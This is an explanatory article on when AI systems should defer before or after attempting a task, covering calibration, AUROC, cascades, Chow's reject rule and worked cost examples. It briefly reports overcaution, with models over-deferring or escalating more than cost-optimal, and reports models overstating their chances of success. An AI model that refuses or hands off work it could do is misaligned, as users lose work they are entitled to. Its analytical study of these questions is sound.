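# When an AI should decide to defer: before attempting a task or after

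## What does it mean to defer before or after an attempt?

An AI system defers when it declines a task, hands it to a person or a stronger model, or calls a tool such as a search engine, instead of answering unaided. Deferral matters because language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A system that recognised its likely failures could defer on those tasks and answer the rest itself. It can make this decision before an attempt, based on the task alone, or afterwards, when it also has a result to inspect. Deciding beforehand avoids the work of an attempt that would fail, but the system has less evidence than it would after trying.

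### A bug report at three moments

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who is thinking of giving an error in a login service to a coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it has a fix. Before the agent writes any code, she asks for the chance of success and gets an estimate of 72%, because the error message points to the problem and the fix follows patterns already in the codebase. Part way through, a second agent estimates 78%, because the coding agent has found the cause and knows what to add. Once the patch is complete, a reviewing agent gives it a 92% chance. Another reviewer, told to look for bugs, still gives it 85%, but the patch fails.

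Each of these figures is based on different information. In the experiments behind the example, the agent that estimates before the attempt gets the bug report and read-only access to the code, including its version history. The researchers didn't let it run code or tests because it might anchor on its own half-finished fix. The midway agent gets the record of the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run. The reviewer gets the bug report and the finished patch, already applied to the code. All of them run on the same model as the agent that writes the patch, so that differences between the estimates reflect differences in information rather than ability.

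### Forms of deferral and the two checks

If the engineer's agent had doubted that it could fix the bug, it could have declined the report, which is *abstention* if nobody else takes the task over. It could have passed the report to a human colleague or a stronger model, which is *escalation*. Or it could have called a tool, such as a search of the library's documentation, and still delivered a fix with that help. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" more broadly, for any refusal to answer, including refusals of harmful requests. A model may refuse a harmful request that it could have carried out perfectly, because that refusal depends on what the user wants, while deferral out of doubt depends on what the system can do.

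An *advance check* is the system's decision, before any attempt, to attempt a task or defer. The system bases this decision on the task and whatever else it can inspect with little effort, and relies on *in-advance confidence*, its estimate of the probability that it will succeed. An *after-the-fact check* is the decision, once a candidate result exists, to release it or defer. It relies on *after-the-fact confidence*, the estimated probability that the result is correct. Both confidence terms come from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025). The simplest rule for either check is to attempt the task, or release the result, if the confidence meets a threshold. The threshold depends on how undesirable failures and handovers are.

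A decision to defer comes after an attempt if the system has already produced a candidate answer, whether or not anyone has seen it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) apply this criterion to earlier methods. One popular technique draws several answers to the same question and measures how far they agree. It counts as deferring after an attempt even if the system shows the user none of the answers, because the system has already used the compute to generate them. In their own method, a model chooses between "self-solve" and "delegate" without first generating a candidate answer.

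When several models are available, the same distinction separates two designs, which Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues (2025), in *Doing More with Less*, call pre-generation and post-generation routing. In the first, a *router* picks a model for the query before any model has answered. In the second, a *cascade* gets an answer from a cheap model, grades it, and calls a more expensive model if the answer looks unreliable, repeating the step if there are more models to try. The router therefore has to predict from the query how well each model would do, while the cascade can examine an actual answer but may have to pay for several.

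### Three probabilities: P(IK), P(True) and P(IS)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced the notation that most later work uses. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular proposed answer being correct. To obtain it, the researchers had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and answer together and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated without a proposed answer. The researchers usually computed it with a small extra output layer on the model, trained to make this prediction from the question. The correct value of P(IK) is the share of right answers when the model answers the question many times with the normal randomness in its wording.

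Under that definition, even a perfect check before an attempt can only sort tasks, while a check afterward can also separate good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in seven tries out of ten. Before an attempt, the best possible estimate of success is 70%, because the answer has not been produced yet. Once the answers exist, a perfect judge would give 100% to the seven correct ones and 0% to the other three. If p(x) is the true chance of success on task x, and q(x, y) is the chance that a particular answer y is correct, then p(x) is the average of q(x, y) over the answers the model might produce.

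Real judges may not gain that advantage, and in the engineer's case the later estimates were further from the truth than the first. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures the two abilities separately. It compares average confidence between tasks, which reflects only how hard each task is, and it compares confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task, where difficulty is constant. A judge could do well on the first comparison and no better than chance on the second.

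For agents, Kaddour and colleagues generalise P(IK) to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", which they define as the probability that an agent built on model M succeeds at task t, given an information state I. Recalling the capital of France takes one step, whereas fixing a bug takes a sequence of file edits, commands and test runs, any of which can go wrong. The information state may contain only the bug report, the partial record of an attempt, or the finished patch, so P(IS) can be estimated before, during or after the attempt. The engineer's 72%, 78% and 92% are all estimates of P(IS), and each is hard to interpret without knowing what information it was based on.

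### Calibration, ranking and coverage

A confidence score can have poor calibration, poor discrimination, or both. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match actual success rates. Of the tasks given a 70% chance of success, about 70% should succeed. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks successes above failures. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

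In this invented example, an agent tries to fix ten bugs and succeeds on five. Beforehand, two methods, A and B, each estimated for every bug how confident to be that the agent would succeed.

| Bug report | Outcome | A, stated | A, rescaled | B, stated | B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in an error message | fixed | 95% | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| Wrong default setting | fixed | 95% | 80% | 85% | 50% |
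| Missing import | fixed | 95% | 80% | 85% | 50% |
| Last page of results missing | fixed | 95% | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| Wrong time zone in a report | failed | 95% | 80% | 85% | 50% |
| Slow database query | fixed | 85% | 20% | 85% | 50% |
| Two jobs overwrite each other | failed | 85% | 20% | 95% | 50% |
| Memory leak in a parser | failed | 85% | 20% | 85% | 50% |
| Login fails across two services | failed | 85% | 20% | 95% | 50% |
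| Upgrade corrupts old files | failed | 85% | 20% | 85% | 50% |

Method A is overconfident at both 95% and 85%. Four in five of the tasks it gives a 95% chance of success succeed, and one in five of those it gives 85%. It still ranks the tasks well. Pairing each success with each failure makes 25 pairs, and the success has the higher score in 16, the same score in 8 and the lower score in 1. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 20/25, or 0.80. Method B is about as overconfident, but half of its tasks succeed at each confidence level, so its AUROC is 0.50.

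If a developer replaces each stated figure with the actual success rate for that figure, both methods become perfectly calibrated. The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual rates, falls from 0.40 for A and 0.39 for B to zero. On real data, the developer would fit the correction on one set of tasks and use it on another, so the match would be rougher. The AUROCs don't change, because rescaling cannot separate tasks that received the same score and has no information for reordering the rest. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate successes from failures. Rescaling lowers it from 0.38 to 0.16 for A, but only from 0.40 to 0.25 for B, which is the score anyone would get by answering 50% every time.

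The difference matters when the agent chooses which tasks to keep. *Coverage* is the share of tasks it answers itself, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on that share. Suppose the agent keeps any task with an estimated chance of success of at least 60%. Using A's stated figures, it keeps all ten tasks, so coverage is 100% and selective accuracy is 50%. Using A's rescaled figures, it keeps only the first five, so coverage falls to 50% and selective accuracy rises to 80%. It still makes the mistakes of deferring the slow database query, which it would have fixed (*over-deferral*), and keeping the time-zone bug, which it gets wrong (*under-deferral*). Using B's rescaled figures, the agent either keeps all ten tasks or defers all ten, whatever the threshold.

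Definitions of over-deferral vary. One measure listed by Wen and colleagues counts every declined question that human annotators consider answerable. If a competent engineer could fix all ten bugs, that measure would count all five of the agent's handovers as over-deferral, even though the agent would have fixed only one of those five bugs had it tried.

Selective accuracy should also be reported with coverage. An agent that fixed the typo and deferred everything else would have perfect selective accuracy but would have done only a tenth of the work. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that scores combining accuracy and coverage assign an unstated value to deferral. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate counts it as a right one, and subtracting the hallucination rate from overall accuracy counts it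 as halfway between. The paper instead compares methods' error rates at equal coverage.

GPT-5.2-Codex showed both faults when it reviewed finished patches in a study by Kaddour and colleagues. Its probability estimates had a calibration error of 0.42. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits an S-shaped curve from stated to actual probabilities, cut that error to 0.01 but left the AUROC at 0.58 because it preserves the order of the estimates. A reviewer that ranks patches only slightly better than chance can be well calibrated only if its estimates stay close to the overall success rate, here 35%, on most patches.

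A model can attempt about the right share of questions and still often misjudge which ones it can solve. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a trained model chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics questions itself, and it was able to solve 81.8% of the set. Only 79.0% of its individual choices were right, compared with about 71% if it had picked the same share of questions at random.

### Where "before" shades into "after"

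Reasoning models make an advance check harder to define because they write a long chain of intermediate text, often hidden from the user, before they reply. If a user asks such a model how likely it is to solve a short programming problem, the model can solve the problem in that text before reporting its confidence. The reported confidence then reflects a completed attempt, even though it appears to have been given in advance.

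Barkan and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. For short tasks, drawn from a set of 1,140 Python problems, they set the models' reasoning budget to zero. They could leave reasoning on for repairs to real software projects, with up to 70 tool calls each, because no model could finish those in its hidden reasoning. They consider the first measure a significant limitation, and it is one, because confidence from a model with its reasoning switched off may be a poor guide to the same model in ordinary use.

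Some models also have no switch for turning reasoning off. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) uses Qwen3, which has separate thinking and non-thinking modes, and GPT-OSS, which offers low, medium and high reasoning effort. The GPT-OSS setting can shorten the reasoning but not remove it.

A model's confidence can shift during reasoning even if it does not finish the task there. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, argues that reasoning converges on a conclusion and so raises the probability of the final answer before the model writes it. Length does not seem to be the cause, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence. Confidence measured after the reasoning but before the written answer is therefore already partly a judgement on an answer.

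Researchers can test how much this affects a given advance check. The model of Yang and colleagues writes a short rationale before choosing to solve or delegate, and a rationale could in principle contain most of a solution. In one setting, the rationale and decision together took about 151 tokens (word fragments). When they had the model state its decision first, its choices were about as good in the three settings they tried, which suggests that the rationale was not in effect an attempt at the task. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) examines an even earlier point, the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. On 444 programming tasks, that state already carried information about whether the first attempt would pass its tests. No candidate answer exists at that point, so a check that uses this signal is still an advance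 check, even if some of the work towards an answer has begun.

In long agent runs, each step has its own before and after. In *Critic Experience Bank* (2026), a second model scores each action the agent proposes before the agent carries it out, and another judges after the run whether the step was productive. A check before the thirtieth action also comes after the first twenty-nine. The midway estimate in the engineer's case likewise comes after some steps and before others, and *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that such estimates become informative only near the end of a run.

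## When is an attempt worth its cost?

An attempt is worth making when its expected cost is lower than the cost of deferring straight away. Let *a* be the cost of the attempt, in computation and waiting time; *D* the cost of deferring, such as a colleague's time or the fee for a stronger model; and *L* the loss when the system releases a wrong result. All three must be in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes. Let *p* be the system's chance of success, and suppose that a correct result costs nothing beyond the attempt.

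### Why the two thresholds differ

Suppose first that nobody will check the result, so the system releases whatever it produces. Attempting costs *a* for certain and *L* with probability 1 − *p*, which averages *a* + (1 − *p*)*L*. Deferring costs *D*. The system should therefore defer beforehand if

*p* < 1 − (*D* − *a*)/*L*.

Once the attempt is over, the system has spent *a* whatever it does next. Releasing the result has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, where *p* is now the after-the-fact confidence, and deferring still costs *D*. It should defer if

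*p* < 1 − *D*/*L*.

With *a* = 2, *D* = 10 and *L* = 40, the thresholds are 0.80 before the attempt and 0.75 after it, a gap of *a*/*L* = 0.05. If a task has a 78% chance of success, attempting it has an expected cost of 2 + 0.22 × 40 = 10.8. This is more than the 10 for deferring, so the system should defer. If it has already tried and its estimate is still 78%, releasing has an expected cost of 8.8, which is less than 10, so it should release. The two answers are consistent because the system can avoid the attempt's cost of 2 only before it tries.

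*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a version for an agent that can escalate to a stronger model at any step. If the stronger model is always right, the threshold is 1 − *D*/*L* + *r*/*L*, where *r* is the cost of the remaining steps. In the example, the threshold falls from 0.80 at the start to 0.775 halfway and 0.75 at the end. The formula doesn't include the cost of steps already taken, so a long and expensive run is no reason to defer or to continue, except through what it reveals about the chance of success.

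### Chow's rule and the price of deferring

Chow published the threshold for a finished result in 1970, as a rule for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. The system rejects the input when the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the cost of rejecting. Here the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L* and the cost of rejecting is *D*, which gives 1 − *D*/*L* again. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates the rule with a rejection cost of 0.2 and an error cost of 1. The classifier answers whenever its probability of being right is above 0.8. The estimate of that probability only has to be on the correct side of the threshold, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

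An estimate that falls on the wrong side of the threshold can lead an AI to attempt a task it should defer, or defer one it should attempt. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of input.

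Language models have their own thresholds for escalating, which may be unrelated to how bad errors and handovers are for the user. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured these thresholds in *Act or Escalate?*, using decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They gave each model a rule of thumb and how often it had been right, asked for a prediction, and then asked whether to act on it or escalate. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, which means the fitted line predicted that the model would escalate more than half the time even with perfect information. Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 53% would suit a user for whom an error is about twice as bad as a handover, and a threshold of 91% would suit one for whom it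 is about eleven times as bad.

Stating the costs helped some models more than others. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which means it should attempt a task only if it is at least 75% likely to be right, its share of cost-optimal decisions rose from 64.7% to 75.8%. More reasoning raised it to 87.1%. Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B (62.0% to 63.9%), but also turning on its reasoning brought it to 78.8%. A developer who knows the costs may do better to apply the threshold in ordinary code and use the model only to estimate the chance of a correct answer.

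The cost of deferring also has to include the helper's mistakes. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that for two models the best rule is to call the second only if its chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of the call. Here, *D* is the helper's fee plus its error rate times *L*. If *L* is 40, a *D* of 10 could be a fee of 6 and a 10% error rate. If the same helper were right only half the time on some kind of task, *D* for that task would be 26, and the system should release any result with at least a 35% chance of being correct. The first model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer if the helper is equally accurate on every task. It can mislead when the helper is a specialist, because the helper may be even worse than the first model on the tasks where the first model is least confident.

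Some organisations cannot assign a cost to a handover. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) notes that the costs of errors and rejections may not have the same units. A hospital might instead set a maximum error rate among released answers and ask for the highest coverage within it, or set a minimum coverage and ask for the fewest errors. Both of these formulations have the same kind of solution as the cost-based one, a cut-off on expected loss. Choosing an error target therefore implicitly sets a ratio of *D* to *L*.

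### The option to defer later

The threshold of 0.80 is too strict if the system will check its result. A failed attempt then need not become a released error, because the system can still defer. Writing *p′* for the after-the-fact confidence, an attempt is worthwhile when

*a* + E[min(*D*, (1 − *p′*)*L*)] < *D*.

For each result the attempt might produce, the system defers or releases the result, whichever has the lower loss. E is the average of that lower loss over the possible results.

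If a check is free and never wrong, a success costs *a* and a failure costs *a* + *D*, so the condition becomes *a* + (1 − *p*)*D* < *D*, or *p* > *a*/*D*. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.20. *L* drops out because the system never releases a wrong result. A task with a 30% chance of success is therefore worth attempting only with the check.

*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI study of professional work such as reports and spreadsheets, applies a formula of this form to time. An expert asks a model for the deliverable, reviews it, and does the task alone if the result is not good enough. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. Trying the model first therefore saves time if it succeeds on more than about 27% of tasks (109/404), ignoring the few minutes the model takes. The reported results are consistent with this threshold.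 Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the human expert's 12.5% of the time, and trying it first would have slowed experts to 0.87 times their normal speed. Experts would have roughly broken even (1.02 times) with o4-mini, whose work was preferred 29.1% of the time, and been modestly faster (1.12 times) with GPT-5, whose work was preferred 39.0% of the time.

Trying repeatedly does not move that break-even point, but it increases the time lost or saved on either side of it. Experts who kept resampling until they got an acceptable result would have worked at 0.46 times normal speed with GPT-4o and 1.39 times with GPT-5. Even if a model never failed, experts would still have to review its work, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that review time caps GPT-5's speed-up at 3.6 times. The formula overstates how well checking afterward works, since it assumes that the reviewer catches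 every bad result. It also understates how often the model's work is usable, because the most common kind of losing deliverable was one that graders considered acceptable but weaker than the expert's.

The benefit of the check is its *value of information*, a concept from decision theory that goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). It is the expected loss of the best decision without the information minus the expected loss of the best decision with it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when an assistant should ask its user a question. For each candidate question, the method estimates how much the answer would improve the final action on average and subtracts a penalty for asking. The assistant asks only if the result is positive.

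Free information never makes the best decision worse. SIPTA's *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a lecture from a summer school on probability, gives the theorem that if an agent can postpone a decision to see a free experiment whose outcome might change that decision, postponing is strictly better. An attempt followed by a check is such an experiment, except that it costs *a*, and the check is worth nothing if it could not change the decision.

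Medicine has a standard way of finding when a test can change a decision. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer split the single probability at which a doctor should start treatment into two. Below the lower one, the doctor should rule out the disease without testing, and above the upper one, treat without testing. A check splits the 0.75 threshold for releasing a finished result in the same way. Suppose the check is free, catches 70% of wrong results and wrongly flags 10% of right ones. A result with a 50% chance of being right before the check has a 75% chance after passing, and one with about a 95% chance before the check has a 75% chance after being flagged. The system should therefore defer below 50% even if the result passes, and release the result above about 95% even if the check flags it.

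Including the cost of the attempt gives the advance threshold for this imperfect check. Attempting and then following the check costs, on average,

2 + *p* × 0.1 × 10 + (1 − *p*) × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40) = 21 − 18*p*.

With the check, the expected cost of an attempt is below 10, the cost of deferring, when *p* is above 0.61. The check is most useful at *p* = 0.80, where attempting without it would cost the same as deferring. There it lowers the expected cost from 10 to 6.6. If running the check cost more than 3.4 units, it would not be worth running on any task.

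*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies a related choice between committing to an answer and verifying it first, such as whether a programmer should write a test before fixing a suspected bug. In the paper's simplest puzzle, one of several boxes holds a prize, and each look inside a box multiplies the eventual reward by a factor below 1. The best policy is to commit as soon as the probability that one box holds the prize exceeds that factor. If each look reduces the reward by 10%, the threshold is 90%. The less a check reduces the reward, the more confidence is needed before committing. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, could follow this policy when given the probabilities.

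Ignoring the option to decide later can lower accuracy and waste compute. In a simulation by Shaikh, an agent works through 40 steps with a 60% chance of success overall, and each step gives a noisy hint of how the run will end. A rule that compares only escalating now with finishing regardless has a threshold of 0.828 at the first step, and it escalated 62% of queries there. The best policy kept its threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, because one more step used little compute and brought more evidence. At the last step, the threshold rose to 0.75. This policy reached 96.0% accuracy at a compute cost of 0.111 per query, against 93.4% at 0.129 for the simpler rule. When the compute cost of each step was ten times higher, the best threshold was close to 1 for the first half of the run, so the agent should nearly always have escalated at once. The simulation was designed to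 give informative hints, and a real agent's may be much weaker.

### A worked example with 1,000 tasks

Whether it is better to defer before or after an attempt depends on the mix of tasks as well as the thresholds. Suppose a system faces 800 easy tasks, each with a 90% chance of success, and 200 hard tasks, each with a 20% chance. The costs are still *a* = 2, *D* = 10 and *L* = 40. The check after each attempt is the free one described above, which catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes, and the system releases whatever passes.

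The formula 21 − 18*p* gives a cost for attempting and checking of 4.8 for an easy task and 17.4 for a hard one. The cost is high for a hard task because a result that passes the check is still more likely to be wrong than right. Here, a "perfect" advance check sorts easy tasks from hard ones without error but does not identify which easy tasks will fail.

| Policy | Attempts | Handovers | Wrong results released | Total cost |
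|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer everything | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Attempt and release everything | 1,000 | 0 | 240 | 11,600 |
| Attempt everything, then check | 1,000 | 244 | 72 | 7,320 |
| Perfect advance check alone | 800 | 200 | 80 | 6,800 |
| Both checks | 800 | 328 | 24 | 5,840 |

Either check alone is much better than none. Using only the advance check releases slightly more wrong results than using only the later check, but it costs less because it leads to fewer attempts and handovers. Using both cuts the released errors to 24 but requires more handovers than either alone.

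The value of each check depends on whether the system also has the other. Without a later check, sorting the tasks in advance saves 3,200, because it lowers the total from 10,000 for deferring everything to the 6,800 in the table. With a later check, sorting saves only 1,480, because the later check would have caught many of the failures on hard tasks.

A real advance check makes mistakes. Suppose it misreads a share *m* of each kind, so that the system defers some easy tasks and attempts some hard ones. Each deferred easy task costs an extra 5.2 (10 instead of 4.8), and each attempted hard task costs an extra 7.4 (17.4 instead of 10). With both checks, the total is

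5,840 + (800 × 5.2 + 200 × 7.4)*m* = 5,840 + 5,640*m*.

That reaches 7,320, the cost of attempting and checking everything, when *m* is about 26%. If the advance check errs more often than that, using both checks costs more than using only the later one. Without a later check to catch some of the consequences, the advance check has much less room for error. The total cost is then 6,800 + 8,000*m*, which passes 7,320 at a misreading rate of 6.5%.

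We can use these rates to calculate each check's AUROC for predicting success. The perfect advance check scores 0.81 rather than 1.0 because 80 of the easy tasks fail and 40 of the hard ones would succeed. At a misreading rate of 26%, the advance check scores about 0.65. The later check scores 0.80, nearly the same as the perfect advance check, but the two lead to quite different costs, so comparing AUROCs is not enough to decide whether to check before or after an attempt.

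### What moves the answer

The next table changes one feature of the example at a time. The last column gives the share of each kind of task that the advance check can misclassify before the system would do at least as well without the check.

| Change | Defer everything | Attempt everything, then check | Perfect advance check alone | Both checks | Tolerable misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
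| None | 10,000 | 7,320 | 6,800 | 5,840 | 26% |
| Attempts cost 5, not 2 | 10,000 | 10,320 | 9,200 | 8,240 | 46% |
| Deferral costs 6, not 10 | 6,000 | 6,344 | 6,000 | 4,528 | 45% |
| Later check catches 30%, not 70% | 10,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 6,800 | 48% |
| 500 tasks are hard, not 200 | 10,000 | 11,100 | 8,000 | 7,400 | 41% |
| Later check is perfect | 10,000 | 4,400 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 0% |

Deciding in advance works best when attempts are costly, deferring costs little, the later check is weak, and many tasks are hopeless. Each of these conditions makes attempting every task cost more than deferring every task, so even a poor advance check improves on treating all tasks alike. However, a misreading rate of 50% would be no better than chance, and the saving falls to zero as the rate approaches the limit in the table.

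The cost of attempts matters in cascades too. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) found that a router beat the best cascade on four of five datasets, mainly by avoiding the cheap model's cost on queries that went to a larger one. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2025) found that accurate estimates are essential before the answer for routing and after it for cascading.

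With a 30% catch rate, the later check is useless on easy tasks. A flagged result there is still right 75% of the time, so releasing it has the same average loss as deferring, and using both checks is no better than using the advance check alone. If the later check is perfect, attempting a hard task has an average loss of 10, the same as deferring it. Sorting the tasks beforehand then doesn't help, and any task sorted wrongly increases the loss. A programmer with a complete set of automatic tests is in this situation and may as well let the agent try whenever an attempt uses few resources.

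### Costs that are unknown or cannot be undone

The example treats the later check as free, but careful review takes time. In a model by Lijo, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to check a draft for errors and ten minutes to repair one. If an error escapes, someone loses 600 minutes. Checking saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below that would take 352 audited drafts with no errors.

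Underestimating the error rate also loses more time than overestimating it. A reviewer who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, while one who believes it is ten times the true value loses about seven. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on briefs drawn from company filings. When given a tenth of the drafting model's true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%.

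The thresholds assume that *p* is the true probability, but a system has only an estimate. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold where finishing and escalating have the same expected loss, the average loss from acting on the estimate is at most *L* times the average gap between the estimate and the best probability the evidence supports. With *L* = 40 and a gap of five percentage points, the bound is 2 units per task, as much as the attempt itself. Failures do the most harm when the system is confident. When 30% of the failing queries in the simulation gave the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the agent's escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%.

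A single figure for *L* also obscures how much errors differ in severity. In *GDPval*, graders judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong), and the time-saving formula does not account for that harm. If 3% of the failures in the worked example each caused a loss of 2,000 and the rest a loss of 40, the average loss would be 98.8, and the threshold for releasing a finished result would rise from 0.75 to about 0.90. When such errors are possible but their frequency is unknown, the estimate of *L* may be much less reliable than the estimate of *p*.

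The cost of deferring may also change during the attempt. A stronger model that takes over midway has to read what the first one did, which adds to the cost, although useful partial work could save it time. A person who receives the task late may have less time to do it. If deferring costs 14 after an attempt and 10 before, the threshold for a finished result falls to 0.65, and trying a doubtful task first becomes less attractive.

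Finally, the model assumes that a failed attempt followed by deferral has no effect beyond the cost *a*. That is reasonable for a draft answer or a patch in a separate copy of the code. But an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a customer's records cannot undo the action by deferring afterward. The cost of the attempt should therefore include the possible damage, and only a check before the action can prevent that damage.

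## How well can a model predict its own success in advance?

In the worked example, sorting tasks before a later check saved money as long as the system misclassified no more than about 26% of easy tasks and 26% of hard ones. At that limit, its AUROC for predicting which attempts would succeed, which is harder than telling easy tasks from hard ones, was about 0.65. Real advance estimates score both above and below that figure. Language models usually rank tasks better than chance before trying them, but the probabilities they state are nearly always too high. Much of the ranking seems to reflect how hard a task is for models in general, rather than what the particular model can do.

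### Asking for a probability

The simplest method is to show the model a task and ask how likely it is to succeed. Barkan and colleagues told each model not to solve the problem yet, warned it that a later failure would be costly, and asked only for a percentage. They ran the attempts separately. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar prompt for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but lets the model think briefly about the number of steps and what might go wrong.

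Barkan and colleagues tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 Python tasks, with reasoning turned off. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks by their likelihood of success, as measured by AUROC. More capable Llama and GPT models showed no clear improvement in overconfidence or ranking. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC tended to rise from a low starting point. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models. A developer with outcomes from similar tasks can correct overconfidence by rescaling the predictions, so weak ranking is the more serious limitation.

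Newer models are still overconfident on agent tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate, from the task description alone, their chance of completing tasks such as configuring a server or repairing code through typed commands. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two much smaller models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. All three gaps were two or three points wider on the harder benchmark, because the models' success rates fell more than their forecasts did.

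On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 and 0.40 for the smaller models (lower is better). All three models would have scored better by forecasting their own average success rate for every task. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of its attempts, so a constant forecast of 72.8% would have scored about 0.20. The smaller models would have scored about 0.25 and 0.24 in the same way. The forecasts may still have ranked the tasks usefully.

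The overconfidence is greater still in research mathematics. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions, and give a probability for each. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model then worked on these for about three weeks, using literature search, computation and parallel copies of itself. It solved nine, or 10.3%, although its average forecast chance of success was 61.7%.

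The model's forecasts nevertheless had an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 3 of the 61 problems to which it gave less than a 70% chance of success, 3 of the 17 it rated from 70% to 79%, and 3 of the 9 it rated at 80% or above. With the worked example's threshold of 0.80 for attempting a task without a later check, it would have attempted those nine problems and failed six. The model often mistook a plausible way to simplify a problem for most of a proof. It rated one problem at 90%, for example, but could only reduce it to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

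The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerates its overconfidence. Forecasters who keep only the tasks they think are likely to succeed will keep many whose difficulty they have underestimated. An agent that attempts only tasks above a threshold selects them in the same way, so its forecasts may be less accurate for the tasks it attempts than for all the tasks it sees. The AUROC is also imprecise because it depends on nine successes, some of which were linked. One argument settled two problems and another settled three.

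### Asking before the model answers

Producing an answer can raise a model's stated confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method to avoid this, *Answer-Free Confidence Estimation*, which uses two separate prompts. The first shows the model ten questions and asks how many it can answer correctly. The second asks only for the answers. For comparison, the researchers also used a quiz-style prompt in which the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. Both methods produce the same kind of estimate, so the main difference is whether the model makes it before or after answering.

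On expert-level physics questions, estimating beforehand cut the calibration error of Claude 3 Sonnet from 65.0 to 16.7 percentage points, and that of GPT-4o from 32.2 to 21.1. But on college biology, where Claude 3 Sonnet answered about 90% of questions correctly, its error rose from 7.9 to 17.1 points because its estimates were now too low. Part of the benefit on hard questions may therefore come from lower confidence on all questions. Only GPT-4o's estimates became clearly more sensitive to difficulty, while those of Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B still varied little between easy and hard questions.

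These models date from 2024. The method gives one estimate for each batch of ten questions, which could help someone decide whether to hand over a whole batch or subject, but it doesn't identify which questions to defer.

### Asking about effort and ability

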